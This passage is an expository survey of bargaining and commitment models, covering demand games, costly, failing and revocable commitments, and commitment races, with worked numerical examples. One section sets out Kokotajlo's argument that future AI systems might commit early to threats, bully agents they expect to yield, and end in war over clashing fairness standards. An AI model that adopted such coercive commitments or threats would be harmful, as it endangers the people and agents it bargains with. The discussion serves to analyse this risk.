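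The responder can work this out too. If it expects the proposer not to commit, it can safely commit to 10 of the 12 euros and leave the proposer with 2, the same amount the proposer would get without a deal. An agent entitled to the whole remainder may therefore get very little. Miettinen and Perea point out that this outcome reverses the usual prediction for the ultimatum game, in which the proposer takes all the gains from agreement.

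This argument takes the responder's commitment as fixed while the proposer decides. That is reasonable if the responder cannot see or predict the proposer's decision. But if the responder could see that the proposer had committed to 6, its best reply would be 6 instead of 10, and the commitment would earn the proposer 4 euros. An agent entitled to the remainder therefore has no reason to commit blind, but it has a strong reason to commit first, where the other side can see it. This means that giving it the remainder does not remove the race. In the experiment, proposers did commit, typically to an even split, even though they had to do so blind.

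Assigning the remainder by role also requires the agents to know who has which role. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) instead makes who gets it depend on the agents' own choices. In each period, an agent may commit to at least half the pie at a small cost or stay flexible. A flexible agent that meets a committed one gets whatever is left. Two committed agents never leave a remainder, because each has demanded at least half. If both are flexible, they repeat their most recent division, which Pei calls the status quo.

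Suppose the status quo gives an agent 60 units and it considers committing to 55, in a period whose outcome does not affect later ones. If the other agent is flexible, the first agent gets 55 minus the cost of committing, instead of the 60 it would get by staying flexible. If the other agent has committed, it has demanded at least 50, so the two demands overlap and the first agent gets nothing. By staying flexible, it could have had the remainder. Staying flexible is better in both cases. More generally, an agent has no reason to commit to its status quo share or less.

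Under this rule, an agent gives up the remainder as soon as it commits, so it should commit only if it hopes for more than it could get by waiting. Splitting the remainder equally instead lowers an uncertain agent's demand, because the agent can expect part of whatever is left.

### Backup commitments

Two agents with no assigned roles might each seal a backup commitment in a second envelope, stating how much to take from a remainder of a given size. Suppose both initially demand 45 of 100 units, and each has also committed to take 4.9 units from a remainder of 10. They end up with 49.9 each, and only 0.2 units go unclaimed. Claiming 4.9 instead of 5 leaves a little room in case the other agent claims slightly more than half of the remainder.

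The backups are themselves a demand game over a smaller amount, so the agents can again make incompatible demands. Demands of 9 and 1 use up the remaining 10 units exactly, as do demands of 5 and 5, but two demands of 6 exceed the total. If the agents had good grounds for expecting each other to split the 10 units evenly, the same grounds would usually have supported an even split of the original 100. The second game does have lower stakes, provided that a failure there does not undo the first division.

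If the first demands are secure, each agent keeps its 45 units whatever happens to the backup claims, and the most they can lose together is 10. But if overlapping backup claims cancel the whole deal, each agent risks 45 units to gain 4.9. It should then make a backup claim only if it is more than 90% confident that the two claims won't overlap.

With secure demands, further rounds can shrink the loss quickly. If each agent always asks for 45% of what remains, the unclaimed part falls from 100 units to 10, then to 1, and then to 0.1. After those three rounds each agent has 49.95 units, almost an even split, though neither ever asked for exactly half.

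But an agent that expects this has less reason to ask for much at the start. If it expects to get half of any gap, it faces the same choice as under the equal-splitting rule, where the best demand was 33.3 when the opponent's demand was wholly uncertain. In the extreme case, both agents ask for nothing at first and leave all 100 units to the backups, so they play the original game with their second envelopes instead of their first.

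How much the backups save depends on how much the first demands leave unclaimed. Suppose the agents lose an average of a fifth of whatever they dispute in the backup round, as they do when they randomise between 40% and 60% under Nash's rule. If they first demanded 45 each out of 100, they dispute 10 units and lose 2, instead of the 10 they would lose without backups. If they first demanded 10 each, they dispute 80 units and lose 16. If they demanded nothing, they lose 20, the same as if they had randomised in a single round. So an extra round reduces the loss when earlier demands have settled most of the pie, but only postpones the dispute if the agents hold back their claims for later.

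Repetition can also help by giving an agent something to wait for. In the longer version of Miettinen and Perea's game, the agents take turns as proposer, and all commitments lapse after each round. A responder that demands too much gives the proposer a reason to let the round fail, since the proposer will be the responder in the next one. If a unit in the next round is worth δ units now, then with very many rounds and very small commitment costs the first proposer gets δ/(1 + δ) of the pie. For δ = 0.9, the proposer gets about 47% and the responder about 53%, whereas in a single round the responder could take almost everything because the proposer would have no later round to wait for.

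Extra rounds of bargaining help less when they follow overlapping demands than when they follow demands that leave part of the pie unclaimed. In Dutta's 2023 model, an agent that asks for too little cannot claim the rest later, because compatible demands end the bargaining. If the demands overlap and neither agent backs down, both make new demands in the next period. In some equilibria, the agents open with extreme demands and soften them over time. They eventually divide the whole pie, but at δ = 0.9 each period of delay reduces its value by a tenth.

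## Commitments that cost something, can fail or can be withdrawn

In Nash's demand game, two agents who predict each other correctly make overlapping demands only if both demand the whole pie or if they choose their demands at random. This fits what Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, calls the received wisdom, that two parties who know everything relevant about each other will not waste what they are bargaining over. The models he reviews challenge this view with more realistic rules, under which committing costs a little, a commitment may fail, or an agent can withdraw its commitment at a cost.

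### A small cost of committing

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008), two agents choose at the same time whether to stay flexible or commit to a share of the pie at a small cost c. A flexible agent that meets a committed one takes whatever is left. If both are flexible, they use a default division. If both commit and their demands add up to more than the pie, neither gets any of it and each still pays c. Suppose the pie is 100 units, c is 5 and the default division is an even split. Two flexible agents then get 50 each, while two committed agents with incompatible demands each lose 5.

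Most commitments are not worth making. As in Pei's model, an agent does better by staying flexible than by committing to its default share (here, half) or less.

Each agent can therefore expect the other to demand more than half if it commits at all. Any two commitments then add up to more than the whole, so a commitment earns something only against a flexible opponent. A flexible opponent accepts whatever is left, so the agent may as well demand everything. Committing to 60 earns 55 against a flexible opponent and committing to 100 earns 95, while both lose 5 against a committed opponent.

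Because of this tie, demanding everything only weakly dominates demanding 60. Pei restates the argument that makes the dominance strict. Instead of committing to 60, an agent can commit to 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise stay flexible. On average, it then earns 77 instead of 55 against a flexible opponent, and loses at most 3 instead of 5 against a committed one.

Only two options remain:

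| | Other stays flexible | Other commits to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays flexible** | 50 and 50 | 0 and 95 |
| **Agent commits to 100** | 95 and 0 | −5 and −5 |

This game is Chicken again, with higher stakes than the version with demands of 40 and 60. In each of the two pure equilibria, one agent commits and takes the whole pie while the other stays flexible and gets nothing.

In another equilibrium, both agents randomise. If the other agent commits with probability p, staying flexible earns (1 − p)/2 on average and committing earns (1 − p) − c. These are equal when p = 1 − 2c. With c = 0.05, each agent commits with probability 0.9, so they end in conflict with probability 0.81. Each expects 0.05 of the pie, or 5 units. Together they lose an average of 90 units, 81 from conflict and 9 from the cost of committing.

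Lowering the commitment cost c makes conflict more likely and leaves both agents worse off, because it does less to deter them from committing. If c falls to 1 unit, the probability of conflict is 0.96 and each agent's expected payoff is 1 unit. If c rises to 20 units, the probability is 0.36 and each agent's expected payoff is 20 units.

The randomising equilibrium is the only one that treats the two agents alike. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) concludes from this that the only viable alternative to costly conflict is a relationship of authority in which one side gets everything. But an agent that has to guess what the other will do need not randomise. With c at 5 units, it should commit if it thinks the chance that the other stays flexible is above 10%, and stay flexible if it thinks the chance is lower. If both agents put the chance at 20%, both will commit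 and neither will get anything.

The result also depends on the assumption that a flexible agent accepts an offer of nothing, although it would lose nothing by refusing. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, cites work by Li (2010) which indicates that the waste may depend on whether agents choose their demands and decide whether to commit at the same time or one after the other.

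### Commitments that fail by chance

Ellingsen and Miettinen also consider commitments that hold only with probability q. If an attempt fails, the agent is as flexible as if it had never tried, but it still bears the cost. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) describes how a commitment could fail in climate talks. A government might publicly insist that each country's efforts be proportional to its net emissions per head. If new evidence then shows that its own emissions are higher than it thought, it can no longer use that principle to justify its position, so it has more room to compromise.

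One might expect unreliable commitments to tempt agents less. But suppose that commitments hold with probability 0.8 and an attempt costs 5 units. The agent's own average payoffs are then as follows:

| | Other stays flexible | Other tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays flexible** | 50 | 10 |
| **Agent tries to commit to 100** | 85 | 13 |

The figure of 13 is the agent's average payoff of 18 units minus the cost of 5. The agent gets 100 with probability 0.16, when its commitment holds and the other's fails, and 50 with probability 0.04, when both fail. Otherwise it gets nothing.

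Trying to commit is now better whatever the other agent does, so both try. Their commitments clash with probability 0.64, and each agent gets 13 units on average, whereas each would have got 50 if both had stayed flexible. The game has changed from Chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a dominant strategy but both would be better off if neither followed it.

For other values of q and c, trying to commit raises an agent's expected payoff by q/2 − c if the other agent stays flexible, and by q(1 − q)/2 − c if the other also tries. The second amount is smaller, so trying is dominant whenever c is below q(1 − q)/2. Both agents then try, and conflict occurs with probability q².

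If commitments always hold, an agent gains nothing by committing against a committed opponent, so it makes sense for one side to yield. If they can fail, an agent might win the whole pie even against an opponent that has tried to commit. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that the possibility of failure removes the outcomes in which one agent gives way from the start. With an attempt cost of 5 units, trying to commit is dominant for any q between about 11% and 89%. Within this range, less reliable commitments do less damage. At q = 0.5, the probability of conflict is 0.25 and each agent expects 32.5 units.

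Dutta objects to the way these commitments fail. If both attempts fail, both agents back down and take the default split. A very high cost of giving way could force an agent to stick to its demand, but Dutta does not see why chance would force an agent to back down regardless of what the other does. An agent that can choose would rather stick to its demand if it expects the other to back down, so backing down should be a decision within the model.

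### Backing down at a private cost

In Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), each agent decides whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. If the demands add up to more than is available, each agent learns its own cost of backing down, but not the other agent's. Both then choose whether to stick to their demands. Crawford first let the costs take any value in a range, but that version was intractable, so most of his analysis assumes that backing down is either free or too costly to consider.

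According to Dutta, who reproduces the result in a simpler model, Crawford found that efficient equilibria typically exist if the cost of backing down is likely to be prohibitive. If a prohibitive cost is unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. In Dutta's model, an agent that backs down accepts what the other agent offered. If both back down, each gets what the other offered, and they split the rest equally.

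Suppose that each agent has a 40% chance of a prohibitive cost, and that both were going to demand 50. One agent considers raising its demand to 75. If both agents back down whenever it is free, there are four cases:

| Who can back down | Probability | The bolder agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.16 | 0 |
| Only the other agent | 0.24 | 75 |
| Only the bolder agent | 0.24 | 50 |
| Both | 0.36 | 62.5 |

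The bolder agent expects 52.5 units, more than the 50 it would have got for certain. It accepts a 16% risk of getting nothing because it can usually retreat, and it still gets at least 50 if it does. Dutta proves that every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement when the chance of a prohibitive cost is below one half. If the chance were 80%, neither agent could back down in 64% of overlaps, so demanding more than 50 would not increase an agent's expected share.

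For any chance q of a prohibitive cost strictly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the demands overlap. Both agents demand (1 + q)/2 of the pie and back down if it is free. At q = 0.4, each demands 70 units and expects to get 42. At q = 0.1, each demands 55 units and they lose the pie only 1% of the time. So although very weak commitments make some risk of disagreement unavoidable, this risk can be small.

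Weak commitments can still affect the division. *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, by Tatur, begins with the Greek debt negotiations of 2015. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras declared that there was no chance of his government backing down on pensions and labour. In July, he signed a preliminary agreement that violated almost all of his "red lines" in return for an 86 billion euro rescue package. Tatur suggests that such announcements can make sense even when few observers believe them, because they affect the starting point for a later compromise.

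In his model, an agent that tries to commit has only a small chance of being bound, and the other agent cannot tell whether it is. The agents make slightly incompatible demands and almost always settle somewhere between them. As the probability of being bound approaches zero, the division approaches the Nash bargaining solution if the agents are equally likely to be bound and equally skilled at haggling. If one agent is three times as likely to be bound, its share of a simple pie approaches 75 units in the same limit. Crawford's model cannot capture this effect of commitments on the division, because its agents receive a fixed compromise when both back down, whatever they demanded.

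### Costs known in advance

Agents have little reason to demand more than the total between them if both know from the start what backing down would cost. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) studies commitments that agents can revoke at a known cost, which rises with the amount they concede. If their demands add up to more than the total, the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, accounting for these costs. Under certain assumptions about the costs, there is a unique equilibrium, in which the demands add up to exactly the total. An agent gets a larger share if conceding an extra unit would cost it more.

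Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units. For each unit they concede from their commitments, the first agent loses a further k₁ units and the second a further k₂. Their shares are then in the ratio (1 + k₁) to (1 + k₂), so if k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 1, the first agent gets 66⅔ units. A union leader who would lose his job for accepting a low wage therefore gets a better deal than one whose members forgive easily, without ever incurring the penalty.

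Dutta replaces Muthoo's settlement rule by letting each agent choose between sticking to its demand and accepting the other's offer, which incurs the cost of backing down. The equilibria in which agents do not randomise are still efficient, because an agent that expects to back down would do better to demand only what the other's demand leaves and avoid the cost.

Very unequal divisions are unstable here. Suppose that k₁ = k₂ = 1 and that the agents are about to take 80 and 20. If the second agent demands 50 instead, the demands overlap by 30. The second agent will not back down, because it would get 20 but pay 30. If the first agent backs down, it gets 50 and pays 30, which leaves it with 20, so it does, and the second agent gets 50. The second agent's commitment is credible because the first agent's large demand leaves it too little to make backing down worthwhile.

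At 60 and 40 this no longer works, because the second agent would have to create an overlap of more than 40 to have no reason to back down, while the first agent stops backing down once the overlap reaches 30. In this example, every exact fit that gives each agent between 33⅓ and 66⅔ units is an equilibrium. If k₁ = k₂ = 9, the range narrows to between 47.4 and 52.6 units. As both costs grow without limit, only one division remains. On a simple pie, this division gives the agents shares in the same ratio as their costs. It corresponds to a bargaining solution proposed by Ehud Kalai, in which the agents' gains are in a fixed proportion.

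These results are less reassuring for two strangers who guess at each other's demands. If both demand 60 when k₁ = k₂ = 1, either can get 20 by backing down, and either gets 60 if only the other backs down. This is Chicken again, so both may still stick to their demands. If k₁ = k₂ = 9, an agent that backed down would gain 40 units and lose 180, so both stick for certain. A higher penalty for backing down reduces the number of possible equilibria but also makes it harder to recover from a wrong guess.

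Adding more rounds does not necessarily make bargaining wasteful again. Some equilibria of Dutta's repeated game involve delay, but the delay disappears if the agents are familiar enough with each other to abandon any plan that both would rather replace. Under that condition, only one division remains possible as the costs of conceding become very large, and it also depends on how patient the agents are. Modelling later bargaining explicitly can change the result, however. Dutta reports that when Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005) replaced Muthoo's settlement rule with alternating offers, the outcome became efficient only as the cost of delay vanished.

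### When greed helps the other side

When the cost of backing down is uncertain, making incompatible demands is a gamble. Each agent hopes to be stuck with its demand when the other is free to back down. The appeal of this gamble depends on whether a larger demand makes the other agent more likely to stick to its own. Dutta examines this with a model in which both agents have the same cost of backing down. They learn this cost after choosing their demands but before deciding whether to stick to them. Unlike in the previous models by Muthoo and Dutta, the cost does not rise with the amount conceded.

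Dutta finds that if the cost of backing down is either zero or prohibitive, both agents can demand the whole pie in equilibrium. When backing down is free, either agent giving way to the other is an equilibrium, and the agents' expectations about who will do so need not depend on what they demanded. An agent that demands more, leaving the other less, therefore need not be any more likely to have to give way.

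Suppose the cost can take any value from zero to more than the whole pie, and each agent observes it with a very small error. One agent has demanded 80 and the other 60. By backing down, the first can get 40 minus the cost, and the second 20 minus the cost.

- If the cost is above 40, neither backs down.
- If it is between 20 and 40, only the agent that demanded 80 has a reason to back down.
- If it is below 20, each would prefer backing down to disagreement. Because of the small errors, the agents settle on the less risky outcome, in which the greedier one backs down.

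The agent that demanded 80 never gets 80, while the other gets its 60 whenever either agent backs down. Each agent therefore wants to be the more moderate one, and Dutta shows that there is no equilibrium with disagreement once the errors are small enough. This holds for any distribution of the shared cost over the range. If the agents' costs are independent, he also has to assume that high costs are common enough.

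The small errors are only part of the explanation, since Dutta's dissertation includes an example of disagreement without them. Still, allowing intermediate costs seems more realistic than ruling them out, because a politician who breaks a promise can lose a few votes or many.

The efficient results depend on more than the ability to back down. In Muthoo's model and Dutta's model of known costs, agents can foresee who would give way, so they have no reason to make overlapping demands. When the cost is uncertain but shared, a larger demand can strengthen the other agent's position enough to discourage overlap. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a commitment holds with the same probability whatever the agents demand, so nothing restrains an agent from demanding everything. Private information can bring disagreement back even when a larger demand helps the other side. Dutta points out that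 in Crawford's model, a larger demand makes the opponent more likely to stick to its commitment, but the incentive to take the risk remains.

### Commitments that wear off

A commitment can hold at first and lapse later. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies agents that can commit to lasting offers and make new commitments when old ones lapse. In the paper's equilibrium, agents respond only to the current state of the negotiations. They initially make incompatible commitments, then wait until one agent's commitment lapses and reach agreement. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse more quickly.

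A simplified calculation helps explain why. Let each commitment lapse at rate λ per month, and let the agents discount future payoffs at rate r per month. When one agent's commitment lapses, it can accept what the other has left or commit again and continue waiting. The committed agent need only leave enough to make accepting as good as waiting. If this amount is W, the other agent gets 1 − W. Before a lapse, each agent is equally likely to be the first to become free, so

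W = [λW + λ(1 − W)]/(2λ + r) = λ/(2λ + r).

If λ and r are both 5% a month, the agents eventually agree on 66⅔ and 33⅓ units, after an average of 10 months. If commitments lapse at 20% a month instead, they agree on 55.6 and 44.4 after an average of 2.5 months. The free agent gets more in the second case because it could commit again and expect the other side to become free fairly soon. They also lose less to delay, about a ninth of the pie instead of a third.

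Models of reputational bargaining produce similar waiting contests for a different reason. In the best-known version, from Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000), each side may be an obstinate type that never accepts less than a fixed demand. A rational agent can pretend to be obstinate, and its opponent must decide whether to keep waiting. The agent's power comes from its opponent's uncertainty about whether it is obstinate, rather than from a deliberate commitment. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's contest, the agents know the relevant facts about each other and wait because they cannot agree until at least one of them is free of its commitment.

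### Divisions that become precedents

If an agent accepts nothing today, the other side may treat this as normal tomorrow. In Pei's model, agents divide a new pie in every period and fall back on the status quo if both are flexible. When agents cannot influence the future status quo, the elimination argument from Ellingsen and Miettinen's one-period game still applies, so nobody commits to less than the whole pie.

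The result changes if each division becomes the status quo for the next period. Pei shows that equilibria then exist in which both agents commit to exactly half in almost every period, provided they are patient and committing costs little. This holds for any initial division that gives both agents something.

An agent now has a reason to make a costly commitment to half. If it stays flexible and the other agent demands everything, it gets nothing in that period, and the 100–0 division becomes the precedent. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, it can then expect nothing from later periods either.

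The agents cannot commit to half with certainty, though. If one agent were sure to do so, the other could get the same half without the commitment cost by staying flexible. But if an agent were sure to stay flexible, the other could take advantage by demanding everything. The agents therefore randomise between demanding half, demanding everything and staying flexible. Pei's equations give the probabilities when an agent's payoff equals its number of units, commitment costs 1 unit and next period's payoffs are worth 99% of this period's. Each agent commits to half about 99% of the time, stays flexible about 1% of the time and demands everything in about one period in 5,000. Each expects about 49 units per period.

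Unlike some earlier models of repeated division, this one does not depend on a threat to waste future pies. An agent that gets nearly the whole pie under the status quo can expect to keep that share. But Pei proves only that such efficient equilibria exist, so the agents still need compatible expectations about which equilibrium they are playing. They also need to bargain repeatedly, because two agents that divide a single pie have no later periods in which a precedent could hurt them.

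### Unanimity and majority rule

With three or more agents, it matters how many must agree to a division. Under a unanimity rule, any single agent can block a deal. The European Union requires unanimity for some decisions, and the European Commission complained in 2019 that this had blocked important proposals for years.

Miettinen and Vanberg add commitments to a standard model of voting on how to divide a pie. In every round, each agent can commit to rejecting any proposal that gives it less than a chosen amount. Each commitment fails independently with some probability. The agents see which commitments held, and then a randomly chosen agent proposes a division. If too few agents accept, a new round begins with new commitments.

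Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which all agents make the most aggressive commitments and hope that everybody else's will fail. With three agents, a deal is then possible only if at least two commitments fail. If each holds with probability 0.8, this happens in about 10% of rounds. An agent could make a deal more likely by demanding no more than it would get by waiting, but it would then gain nothing from the deal.

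Moderate demands can also be an equilibrium if commitments are reliable enough. If commitments are too unreliable, as in Crawford's model, at least one agent will prefer to demand more, hoping to take what is freed up if another agent's commitment fails. The reliability needed for an efficient equilibrium rises with the number of agents, so large groups that require unanimity are especially prone to delay.

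This delay disappears under any voting rule weaker than unanimity, even one that requires all but one agent to agree. If two votes out of three are enough, the proposer needs only one partner and will choose whichever agent demands less. Each agent can then secure its place by demanding slightly less than its rival. This competition lowers demands until no agent asks for more than it would get by waiting, and the agents agree in the first round.

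Two agents dividing a pie cannot compete in this way, because each needs the other's agreement. A proposer whose opponent demands too much has no one else to turn to.

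## The race to commit first

Most of the models so far fix when the agents commit. In practice, an agent can often choose when to commit, and it wants the other agent to learn of its commitment before the other has committed. Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this incentive can drive even very capable agents to commit too early, with disastrous results. He had future AI systems in mind, but most of the argument applies to any agents that can bind themselves. He described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and "weakly held".

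### The argument step by step

The agents in the argument choose actions only for their expected consequences, and don't care how their options came about. If such an agent learns that the other has committed to taking 80 of 100 units, it accepts the remaining 20, even if the other agent set up this choice to exploit it. Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards because they give in this way, and also bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating.

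Reputation can stop an agent from yielding. Even a child who thinks only of consequences will keep their lunch money if handing it over would lead to much more bullying later. Kokotajlo accepts that this is usually so, but his argument concerns cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for it to matter. He adds that repeated dealings don't guarantee protection, since the folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including very unequal ones.

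To profit from the other side's willingness to back down, an agent needs a binding commitment that the other side believes. Schelling doubted that people and nations have any simple way to make one, but an AI system might only have to change its own code. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study commitments made through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that their creators can't control once they are running and whose contents are usually public. In their simplest example, one agent chooses whether to give a second agent a coin, and the second can then start a nuclear war. Without commitments, the first agent keeps the coin, because nobody would start a war over it. But if the second agent can first deploy a program that starts the war unless it receives the coin, the first agent hands the coin over.

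Landis and Schwartzbach note that being the first to deploy such a program is generally an advantage. But commitments change nothing if all the agents have the same favourite outcome and would reach it anyway. Agents dividing a pie are in nearly the opposite situation, since each wants what the other would have to give up.

So far this is Schelling's reasoning applied to agents with better tools. Kokotajlo's main addition is about how much the agents think before they commit. Suppose two agents who first think carefully about bargaining make incompatible commitments 10% of the time, while two who commit immediately do so 40% of the time. If their commitments are compatible, each gets 50 units; otherwise, both get nothing. If one commits immediately while the other is still thinking, it gets 80 and the other gets 20.

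Each agent does better by committing immediately, whatever the other does. It expects 80 units instead of 45 if the other is thinking, and 30 instead of 20 if the other also commits immediately. Both therefore commit immediately and expect 30 each, though they would have expected 45 each if both had thought first. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a pot of money grow. Both gain if the game goes on for a long time, but each wants to end it just before the other does.

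Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent could make such a stupid commitment, because it may be much less wise when it commits than it will be later. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she had no way to make the threat binding.

Another objection is that people rarely carry out brutal threats or fight costly wars over how to divide something, so AI systems needn't either. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems can make credible commitments more easily than people can, that some may be harder to retaliate against, and that they may not believe they live among others who would bully them if they showed weakness. He adds that people do fight such wars, especially where no authority governs them.

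A third objection is that an agent that falls for this argument would fall for any argument for acting before it is too late, and would therefore be too foolish to be dangerous. He answers only briefly, saying that he hopes this is true but would not count on it. A stronger reply is that committing at once is the better choice in the numerical example whatever the other agent does, so an agent need not be gullible to make it. But the example assumes that an agent still thinking will accept 20 units when it learns of a demand for 80. If that agent had a policy of refusing, and the other agent knew this, committing first would gain nothing.

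### Earlier in knowledge, not in time

Suppose one agent seals its demand on Monday and the other seals its own on Friday without learning anything about the first. The first agent has no advantage, because the other could not respond to its demand. Any advantage depends on how much each agent knows about the other when it commits. Kokotajlo imagines each agent learning about the others on its own subjective timeline and yielding at each point to the commitments it has learned of so far.

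The side that commits later can have the advantage that usually belongs to the first mover, if the other side can predict its commitment. Suppose B will run a program next week that always demands 80, and A can read the program today. If A has to bind itself this afternoon, its best demand is 20. A commits first, but B has the advantage because A chose its demand in response to B's, and B's program will demand 80 whatever A does.

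Thinking is therefore risky for these agents, because an agent that studies its opponent may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. The advantage goes to an agent that others can easily predict and that doesn't try to predict them.

Kokotajlo considers the problem especially severe in acausal bargaining, in which agents that cannot communicate bargain by predicting each other's choices. Others may be following an agent's deliberations as it thinks, so it can't bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking further. It could commit by becoming updateless, which means acting on whatever policy looked best before it made its observations. Kokotajlo compares this to making a set of commitments all at once. But no real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it still has to decide how long to think before becoming updateless.

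### Two fair shares that do not fit

An agent that sees the danger might commit to something moderate, such as taking a fair share and punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that do this after thinking for a while about commitment races. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other judges demands by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

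*Stability, Fairness and random walks in the bargaining problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) treats the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as the two canonical solutions to the bargaining problem. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum gains, and makes that fraction as large as possible. An agent's maximum gain is the most it could gain if the other agent got no more than its disagreement payoff.

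Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but suppose the agents are dividing 100 units and value each usable unit equally, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution still gives each agent 50, because B's limit only rules out divisions other than the even split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 100 units and B at most 50, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3, which is two thirds of the maximum for each.

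| | B follows Nash and demands 50 | B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 33.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows Nash and demands 50** | Exact fit | Gap of 16.7 |
| **A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 66.7** | Overlap of 16.7 | Exact fit |

Although the agents have agreed to be fair, under the rules of Nash's demand game they are still playing a version of Chicken, now over the definition of fairness instead of the shares. A wants both agents to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, while B wants both to use the Nash solution. If each adopts the standard that favours it, both get nothing, as in the earlier example where one agent followed the Nash solution and the other wanted to split the units equally.

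A's Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B's Nash share overlap the most when B can use at most 50 units. They would overlap by only 5.6 units if B could use 80, and by 3.3 if B could use only 20. But under Nash's rule even a small overlap leaves both agents with nothing, and the AI systems in Kokotajlo's example do even worse because each has also committed to punishing the other.

### When the other may not see the demand

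Suppose A commits first, and B sees A's demand with probability p before choosing its own. If B sees the demand, it asks for the rest. Otherwise it asks for 50.

A can get 50 for certain by demanding 50. If it demands 99, it gets 99 when B sees the demand and nothing otherwise, for an average of 99p, where p is the probability that B sees the demand. So A does better by demanding 99 once p is slightly above one half. At p = 0.6, A gets 59.4 units on average and B gets 0.6. The other 40 are lost because B fails to see the demand 40% of the time.

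B can foresee this too, so if it expects A to demand 99, it should ask for 1 even when it can't see A's demand. Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, ask what division the agents might then settle on. Their game is an ultimatum game when p is 1 and Nash's demand game when p is 0. For values in between, they treat every pair of demands that adds up to exactly the whole pie as a possible equilibrium. This counts too many, because A can get a fraction p of the pie on average by demanding all of it, and so would not settle for a smaller share. Many possible equilibria remain even after those are ruled out.

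To choose among them, Fischer and colleagues use risk dominance, a test devised by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. It favours the equilibrium in which the agents would lose more by wrongly preparing for the other one. Consider a division in which A gets a share x of a pie of size 1. If A asks for slightly too much, it loses x, but only when B hasn't seen its demand, so on average it loses (1 − p)x. If B asks for slightly too much when it can't see A's demand, it loses 1 − x. These losses are equal when

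x = 1/(2 − p).

As B becomes more likely to see the demand, A's share therefore rises from half the pie to all of it. Fischer and colleagues tested this on 60 participants in Berlin, mostly students. Each played 60 rounds with changing partners and a pie of 100 units.

| Chance that B sees A's demand | Predicted demand by A | Average demand by A | Average demand by B when it sees nothing | Overlaps when B sees nothing |
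|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 7% |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 49.0 | 5% |
| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 47.8 | 38% |
| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 44.9 | 43% |

The demands changed in the direction that the theory predicts, but by much less, and the most common demand in both roles was always exactly 50. At 70% and 90%, many players in A's role asked for more than half because B would probably see the demand. When B didn't see it, B usually still asked for about half, so their demands often overlapped. B also didn't always yield after seeing the demand. At 90%, players in B's role rejected 22% of the demands they saw, although this left them with nothing.

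### Choosing not to look

B is better off with a low p in this game. If B is sure to see A's demand, A can take almost everything, but if A knows that B cannot see it, B has a good chance of getting half. B may therefore prefer not to look, for the same reason that Schelling thought a bargainer might benefit from being unable to receive letters.

B must make itself unable to look at A's commitment, because a promise not to look isn't enough. Once A has committed, looking can't hurt B and may well help it. If A has demanded 99, B gets 1 unit by looking and nothing by blindly asking for 50. A can foresee that B will be tempted to look, so it demands 99 despite the promise. A must also know that B can't look. Otherwise A may demand 99 because it thinks B is watching, while B asks for 50, and both get nothing.

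Refusing to look is therefore also a commitment, and B has to show it to A before A commits. So there can be a race here too, with B trying to make itself unable to see A's demand and A trying to show B the demand first.

People do not naturally reason this way. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) let players commit to not seeing what the other player would demand. According to the abstract of the published version, players learned to make this commitment, but "only after substantial time".

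Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, finds a similar advantage when two agents take turns making demands and neither sees the other's clearly. In the equilibria he concentrates on, an agent does better if the other sees its demands more precisely, or if it sees the other's less precisely. He suggests, for example, that a firm might benefit from skilled lawyers who write clear contracts and a chief executive who is too busy to study counteroffers. But if both firms do this, their demands no longer influence each other. Two agents who see nothing of each other's demands are back to writing sealed demands. Neither can exploit the other's knowledge of its demand, but both still have to guess what the other will demand.

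### A blurred view of the commitment

So far, B has either seen A's exact demand or seen nothing. B might instead see a signal of A's demand that is occasionally wrong. In *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), Bagwell argues that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose between two actions, S and C. The leader's payoff comes first:

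| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses S** | 5 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| **Leader chooses C** | 6 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader chooses C, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower also chooses C, and each gets 4. If the leader can visibly commit first, it chooses S. The follower's best reply is then S, so the leader gets 5.

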